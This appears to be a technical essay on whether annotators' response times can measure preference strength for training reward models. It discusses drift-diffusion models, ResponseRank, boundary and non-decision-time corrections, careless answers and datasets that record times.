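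If two annotators clearly prefer x and two clearly prefer y, the agreement is 0, the same as if all four preferences had been slight. ResponseRank ranks the pair low in both cases, and so tends to learn a small difference in reward. In one respect this improves on standard reward models, which Zhang and colleagues found favour one response almost as decisively on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agree. But agreement describes how a population divides rather than how much its members care. It can be close to zero when a minority feels far more strongly than the majority, as in the earlier example where 70% of annotators mildly prefer x and 30% strongly prefer y.

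### Control tasks with perfect strength information

A better reward function should also produce better behaviour, so Kaufmann and colleagues trained agents on three simulated robots and a task in which a car merges onto a motorway. Instead of human annotators, a program compared short recordings of behaviour and chose the one with the higher true return. The difference in returns replaced response time as the signal of preference strength. The researchers trained each reward model on 4,000 comparisons, grouped at random into rankings of 16, and repeated each experiment five times.

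Without added noise, ResponseRank's reward models were slightly more accurate for all three robots, and the agents' final return was higher in three of the four tasks. For the Swimmer robot, the return was 168 instead of 21, but the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. For the Walker2d robot, it was lower, at 2,364 instead of 2,532. The clearest improvement was in the merging task, where ResponseRank did better at every noise level, with 12.4 against 11.2 at the highest. Kaufmann and colleagues call these results a first indication. The results support the value of knowing preference strength, but they are not evidence for using response times to estimate it.

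### What ranking within annotators discards

Ranking response times within each annotator removes differences in speed, whatever their cause, but also real differences in how strongly people feel. An annotator with strong preferences on every question will answer all of them quickly, yet their response times can have the same ranking as those of a fast reader who barely cares. This matters a great deal when the two disagree, but hardly at all if they share a reward function, since neither then has stronger preferences than the other.

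Suppose each annotator answers two comparisons. For 70% of them, the drifts are +1 and +0.5, and for the other 30%, they are −4 and −2. As in the earlier example, the average drift in the first comparison is −0.5, so the population prefers y on average. If the minority's preferences were a quarter as strong, with drifts of −1 and −0.5, the average would be +0.4 and the population would prefer x. If we ignore noise, every annotator makes the same choices in both populations and answers the first comparison faster than the second, so the rankings are identical. ResponseRank therefore favours x in both cases.

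With noisy answers, each person's consistency would give some indication of how strong their preferences are. However, ResponseRank fits a single reward function to everyone and doesn't estimate a scale for each person, so it can't replace the population-average estimator, which compares times across annotators.

Echenique and colleagues (2026) connect this problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting procedure based on people's rankings can meet a few basic requirements of efficiency and fairness. They cite d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who trace the difficulty to the assumption that one person's utilities can't be compared with another's. Allowing some comparison makes an average possible. Echenique and colleagues get that comparison from response times by assuming that everyone has the same boundary. ResponseRank doesn't need this assumption because it never compares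 one annotator's times with another's, but for the same reason it has no common scale on which to average their preferences.

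## What must hold before response times can be pooled

A developer who pools response times treats a second of one annotator's time as equivalent to a second of another's. This is safe only if the annotators are about equally cautious, spend about the same time reading and clicking, pay attention, and answer faster when their preference is stronger.

### Equal boundaries

Suppose two annotators both have a drift of v = 2, but one has b = 1/2 and the other, who is more cautious, has b = 1. Their ratios v/b are 4 and 2, so the more cautious annotator's preference appears half as strong. In a Bradley–Terry fit to their choices, it appears twice as strong. Switching from choices to ratios therefore reverses the effect of caution instead of removing it.

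If the annotators share a reward function, pooling their data still gives every estimated difference the right sign and gives stronger preferences larger estimates, but it distorts their relative sizes. The average choice divided by the average time is v divided by a weighted average of the boundaries, in which an annotator with boundary b_i has weight tanh(b_i·v). These weights are nearly equal when preferences are strong, but cautious annotators get more weight when preferences are weak, which raises the weighted average. Suppose half the annotators have a boundary of 0.72 and half have 2.47, the two extremes in the food-risk data. The weighted average is then about 1.6 for strong preferences and 2.1 for weak ones, so strong preferences look up to 30% too large relative to weak ones.

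Unequal boundaries do more harm when annotators disagree. The estimator for anonymous annotators multiplies each choice by a weight w_b(T), which requires a value for b. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries vary, their basic boundary estimate tends to the lowest boundary in the population, because it depends on the fastest answers and the least cautious people give nearly all of these. We calculate that even if only 10% of annotators have b = 1/2, the other 90% have b = 1 and all are indifferent, the two-value formula gives about 0.53 at the setting used for 10,000 answers, which is close to the lower boundary.

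With b set to 1/2, the weight is close to zero at the response times typical of someone with b = 1. If that person's drift is 2, their answers contribute 0.28 on average instead of 2. Suppose half the annotators have b = 1/2 and a drift of −1, and the other half have b = 1 and a drift of +2. The true average drift is +0.5, but the estimate is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.28 = −0.36, which has the wrong sign. A developer who ignored the response times would have got the sign right in this case, because about 63% of the choices favour x.

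The error is smaller when caution is unrelated to what people prefer, because both sides then lose influence. It is also small when all the boundaries lie close together, as Echenique and colleagues point out. For larger differences, they suggest grouping annotators by something observable, such as the type of task, the annotation interface or the demographic pool, and estimating a separate boundary for each group. In the example above, this would recover the correct average if the developer knew which half each annotator belonged to. Grouping doesn't correct for differences within a group. Each group also has to be large, because its boundary estimate depends on a few very fast answers.

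The proportion of slow answers provides a check on the assumed boundary b. In the DDM, stronger preferences only make answers faster, so annotators with a given boundary should not give more slow answers than they would if they were indifferent. If b is 1/2, at most 0.9% of answers should take longer than one unit of time. In the population where 90% have b = 1, about a third of answers take that long. An excess this large shows that something is wrong, although long reading times or interruptions could also cause it.

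A developer with many answers from each person can estimate individual boundaries instead. In *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues propose an estimator that recovers boundaries, drifts and utilities directly from experimental data. It builds on the square-root formula for separating b from v, so it needs far more answers per person than most preference datasets contain.

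### Comparing preferences between people

Even if we fit a separate boundary for each annotator, we still can't be sure how to compare two people's preferences. Suppose an annotator has a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1/2, but their whole deliberation runs four times more slowly than the standard model assumes. The slowdown doesn't change their choices, but it raises their mean time from 0.19 to 0.76. An annotator with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 would produce exactly the same pattern of choices and times. We therefore can't use this data to distinguish a slow thinker with a strong preference from a more cautious person with a weaker one, however many questions they answer.

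The DDM fixes the noise at the same level for everyone, which hides this ambiguity. This is only a choice of units when modeling one person, but with several people it becomes a substantive assumption that a drift of 2 represents the same strength of preference in each of them.

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison, which d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) identified as the source of Arrow's impossibility result. Averaging rewards across people requires their reward differences to be comparable, but not their zero points. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards raises every option's average equally and so changes no decision, but multiplying them by 10 gives that person ten times the influence. Assuming that everyone has the same boundary and noise fixes this multiplier. Echenique and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming a common temperature in the Bradley–Terry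 model, so that everyone's answers are equally random at a given difference in reward.

The main argument for the assumption is that any method of averaging people's rewards needs a common unit. A developer could instead rescale each person's rewards to the same range, but that gives someone who barely cares about any of the questions as much influence as someone who cares a great deal. A unit based on response times can at least reflect differences in how much people care.

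However, the boundary may depend on how much someone cares. A person who thinks a question is important has a reason to wait longer before choosing, and under the common-boundary assumption that extra time counts as a sign of indifference. The assumption also reduces the influence of anyone who is slow for unrelated reasons, such as reading in a second language. It is therefore easier to defend within a fairly uniform pool of annotators than for weighing one social group against another.

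### Giving each annotator a speed

Differences in annotators' speed can cancel the benefit of response times even when everyone shares a reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their ResponseRank simulations with equally fast annotators, which shows how much these differences can reduce accuracy.

| Simulated data | Equal speeds, one ranking for everyone | Unequal speeds, one ranking for everyone | Unequal speeds, ranked within groups |
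|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 81.2% | 73.3% | 82.1% |
| Bradley–Terry | 80.6% | 71.0% | 80.8% |
| DDM | 76.0% | 69.9% | 77.7% |

Unequal speeds cost the pooled ranking 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy.

Psychometricians handle a similar problem in timed tests by estimating a speed for each person. In a model that Wim van der Linden published in 2006, the logarithm of a response time equals the question's time demand minus the person's speed, plus noise. Because many people answer the same questions, a fast person can be identified by consistently finishing them sooner than others.

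Fitting such a model to comparisons and subtracting each annotator's speed is unsafe when the annotators disagree. Someone with strong preferences on every question also answers faster throughout, so the model would count their strong preferences as speed. Ranking within annotators has the same drawback.

Calibration questions might help. If every annotator also answered a few questions on which preferences can't differ, such as which of two numbers is larger, the developer could use those response times to estimate how fast each annotator is in general. The developer would still have to assume that each annotator is as cautious on the calibration questions as on the real ones.

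### Reading and clicking

Recorded response times include non-decision time, which makes strong preferences look weaker. For an annotator with b = 1/2, the correct ratios of average choice to average response time are 2 at a drift of 1 and 12 at a drift of 6. Adding 0.2 to every response time reduces them to about 1.07 and 3.52, so a preference six times as strong looks only 3.3 times as strong. As preferences get stronger, the ratio levels off and can't exceed 1/0.2 = 5. The average choice also levels off, which is the problem response times are meant to solve.

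The constant non-decision time, a, biases the boundary estimate for anonymous annotators even more. Echenique and colleagues show that it adds 3a·√(λ/2) to the two-value estimate, where λ controls how strongly the estimate concentrates on fast answers. With a = 0.2 and the λ used for 10,000 answers, this adds 2.2 to a true boundary of 0.5. Collecting more data increases the error because λ grows with the size of the dataset.

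Their correction measures the average of e^(−λS) at three values instead of two, where S = T + a is the recorded time. Let F(λ) be the logarithm of this average. For large λ,

F(λ) ≈ −aλ − b√(2λ) + log(2C).

Going from λ to 4λ and 9λ multiplies the first term by 4 and 9 and the second by 2 and 3, and leaves the constant unchanged. Three measurements are therefore enough to separate the three terms:

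b ≈ [2.5·F(λ) − 4·F(4λ) + 1.5·F(9λ)] / √(2λ)

a ≈ [−0.5·F(λ) + F(4λ) − 0.5·F(9λ)] / λ.

In the formula for b, the coefficients 2.5, −4 and 1.5 sum to zero, which removes the constant. Their products with 1, 4 and 9 also sum to zero, which removes the non-decision time. The developer then subtracts the estimated a from every recorded time before calculating the weights. Because a is an estimate, some of the remaining times may be negative or so close to zero that their weights are very large. Echenique and colleagues drop answers whose remaining time is below a small threshold that shrinks as the dataset grows, and prove that the estimate still converges to the average drift.

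This correction needs a lot of data. With b = 1.25, the boundary in their simulations, and 10,000 answers, we calculate that the single fastest answer typically contributes most of the average at 9λ. Their experiments use the two-value estimate, so they don't show how well the correction works in practice.

The correction also requires everyone to have the same non-decision time on every question. Echenique and colleagues leave random or varying non-decision times to future work, because a developer would have to learn the boundary, the drifts and the non-decision times together, possibly from one answer per person. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes only that each person's non-decision time is constant. It suggests estimating that time from the data with an older psychological method, which is feasible only when each person answers many questions.

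A constant poorly describes the time people take to read two long texts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how people read when they compare chatbot responses. They recruited 300 people online and had three of them judge each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They blurred the text except near the mouse cursor, so the cursor's path showed what each person was reading and for how long.

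Together, the prompt and the two responses ranged from 52 to 825 words. People spent roughly a third of a second per word on the responses, or about a minute and a half for a pair of average length. This is slower than normal reading, and some participants complained that the blurring slowed them down. But even if they read twice as fast, small variations in reading time would exceed the one to three seconds that people took to choose between snacks or sums of money when researchers tested the DDM.

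Reading time also depends on which response a participant prefers. Participants skipped an average of about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often make up their minds before they finish reading. Timing only what happens after reading therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it misses part of the decision.

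A long text should slow down annotators whichever option they prefer. Echenique and colleagues propose treating text length as an extra feature in ψ, so that it affects the drift instead of adding a constant to the time. This doesn't capture the slowdown, because an extra term in the drift pushes the annotator towards x or towards y. Its weight measures how much people like long answers if the feature is the difference in length, or a tendency to choose x when there is a lot to read if the feature is the total length. A better model would divide the whole drift by some function of length, which the developer would also have to learn.

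Two simpler options are to divide each response time by the number of words and to compare times only between texts of similar length. Kaufmann and colleagues tried the second on MultiPref, but response times still didn't help.

### Careless clicks and interruptions

An annotator who clicks without reading answers very quickly, and the estimator for anonymous annotators gives the fastest answers the largest weights. With b = 1/2, an answer after 0.01 time units has a weight of 48, compared with an average weight of about 2.8 in the earlier example where 70% mildly prefer x and 30% strongly prefer y.

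Suppose 1% of the answers in that example are clicks of this kind. If they all land on x, they add 0.48 to the estimated average drift, which nearly cancels the true value of −0.5. The developer can prevent this by randomising which option appears on the left, so that careless clicks favour x and y equally. But the clicks still add noise, so the developer needs more than twice as many annotators for the same precision. The clicks also lower the boundary estimate from 0.48 to 0.36 at the setting for 10,000 answers.

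Long interruptions, by contrast, do little harm to the anonymous estimator, because it gives very slow answers almost no weight. They affect the ratio of averages much more. Suppose ten annotators have a boundary of 1.44, the average in the food-risk data, and a drift of 1. They take 1.3 seconds on average to decide. If one of them leaves the computer for a minute, the average rises to 7.3 seconds and the estimated difference in reward falls by 82%. The loss that never divides by a response time has the same weakness, because it also depends on the average time. Rankings are more robust, since an interruption can only move one comparison to the bottom of its list.

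Careless answers are common enough to matter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 judgements of pairs of language-model responses and removed 151 (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. De Langis and colleagues removed 1.9% of their trials because the participant had looked at fewer than a tenth of the words.

Deleting very fast answers to remove careless ones can also remove answers that reflect a strong preference. de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that someone may read few of the words out of carelessness or because one response is clearly worse. In the 70/30 example, deleting every answer faster than 0.05 units removes only 8% of the data but changes the estimated average drift from −0.5 to about −0.25, because the deleted answers come disproportionately from the people with the strongest preferences.

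It is therefore safer to identify careless answers by evidence other than speed. A developer can use attention checks, or record whether the annotator scrolled through both texts. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests eye tracking for the same purpose. In crowdsourcing research, a 2016 model by Venanzi and colleagues estimates a range of plausible completion times for each task and treats answers outside it as probably careless. A separate range for each task is better than one cutoff for every question, because a long text takes more time to read than a short one, but quick answers to easy questions can still be misclassified as careless.

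### Whether a slow answer means a weak preference

All these corrections assume that deliberation gets shorter as preferences get stronger. This assumption can fail when someone has to work out the answer. Suppose two chatbot responses recommend different doses of a medicine. An annotator may spend five minutes checking which dose is right and then overwhelmingly prefer the response that gives it. Under the DDM, the five minutes would imply near-indifference.

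Total response time can mix indecision with time spent checking a decision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* reports that pairs of annotators who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 against 315 milliseconds per word. The DDM would predict this direction if disagreement means weak preferences, but the difference is only 7%. People who went back and forth between the two responses were also more likely to disagree. Yet people who reread part of the text were more likely to agree, and rereading takes time too. Most of those who reread something returned last to the response they chose, apparently to confirm their decision.

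These results concern agreement between people, not the strength of one person's preference. Together with the MultiPref results, they suggest that response time is weakly linked to preference strength for long texts, at least when the developer records only the total time.

Many comparisons of chatbot responses may also involve weak preferences, for which response times add little even if the DDM is correct. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally difficult, people would choose the response they prefer about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry difference of 1.4. At that strength and b = 1/2, the answer and time together carry about 35% more information than the answer alone. Some preferences are stronger than others, though, and times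 would help more with the strong ones.

Researchers can also test the DDM directly, because a constant boundary implies that a person's fast and slow answers to the same question are equally accurate. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, instead model people who don't know how much they value the options and lose a constant amount of utility for each unit of time they spend finding out. In their model, quick choices are more likely to be correct than slow ones. They say this matches the observed data better than the classical DDM does.

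A more general DDM can produce this pattern by letting the boundary change during deliberation. If the boundary at time t is b(t), someone who stops at t has gathered evidence of exactly +b(t) or −b(t). The derivation for a constant boundary then gives

P(Z = +1 | T = t) = σ(2·b(t)·v).

If the boundary b(t) falls over time, late answers rest on less evidence and are less consistent. The ratio of averages is also affected, because people with strong preferences stop early, while the boundary is still high. Using a single b then makes their preferences look too weak relative to other people's.

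Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, developed a statistical test for models with general boundaries, based on a theorem about the choice probabilities that such models allow. The formula above shows why a test is possible. Let ℓ(t) be the log-odds of choosing x among answers given at time t, which equals 2·b(t)·v. The average evidence at the moment of stopping is v·E[T], and it is also the average of Z·b(T). Combining the two gives

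v² = E[Z·ℓ(T)] / (2·E[T]).

The choices and times therefore determine the drift and, through ℓ(t), the whole boundary. A DDM with this drift and boundary predicts how often people answer at each moment, which a researcher can compare with the recorded times.

Such a test needs many answers to one question from the same person, or from people with identical preferences. The test would be misleading for a mixed population. In the 70/30 example, 31% of the very fastest answers are x, compared with 71% of those that take half a unit of time. The odds change over time even though everyone follows a DDM with a constant boundary, because people with strong preferences for y answer first.

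A developer with ordinary preference data can still run some simpler checks. They can compare each annotator's response times with the preference strengths they state. They can also train one reward model with the real times and another with shuffled times. If the real times don't improve predictions of new choices, the developer should leave them out. It would also make sense to use only the choices for tasks that require fact-checking.

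### Public datasets with recorded times

Echenique and colleagues report that the standard datasets for training language models on human preferences don't include response times. Some smaller or more specialised datasets do, though they measure different things.

| Dataset | What people compared | Participants | What the recorded time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferRead, from *Tracing How Annotators Think* | Two chatbot responses | 300 | Time spent on each word, measured with the mouse |
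| MultiPref | Two chatbot responses | 227 | The whole annotation, including ratings and written justifications |
| Food-risk | Two gambles over food items | 42 | The choice, including time to perceive the options |
| Snacks, two experiments | A snack and a reference snack, or two snacks | 31 and 39 | The choice, including time to perceive the options |
| Money now or later, from Amasino and colleagues | A smaller sum today and $10 later | 98 after exclusions | The choice, including time to perceive the options |

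The datasets with clean choice times involve short, simple options, while those with chatbot responses either combine the choice with other work or slow down the reading. Of the two language datasets, PreferRead is more promising for studying response times because researchers can separate the time spent on the prompt from that spent on each response. But each participant judged only ten pairs, too few to estimate their decision boundary reliably.

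Recording better data would take little extra software. For each comparison, the interface could store when the texts appeared, when the annotator opened or scrolled through each one, and when they chose. It could ask for ratings and explanations only after the choice. A random code for each annotator would let developers compare a person's times with their other answers without storing a name.
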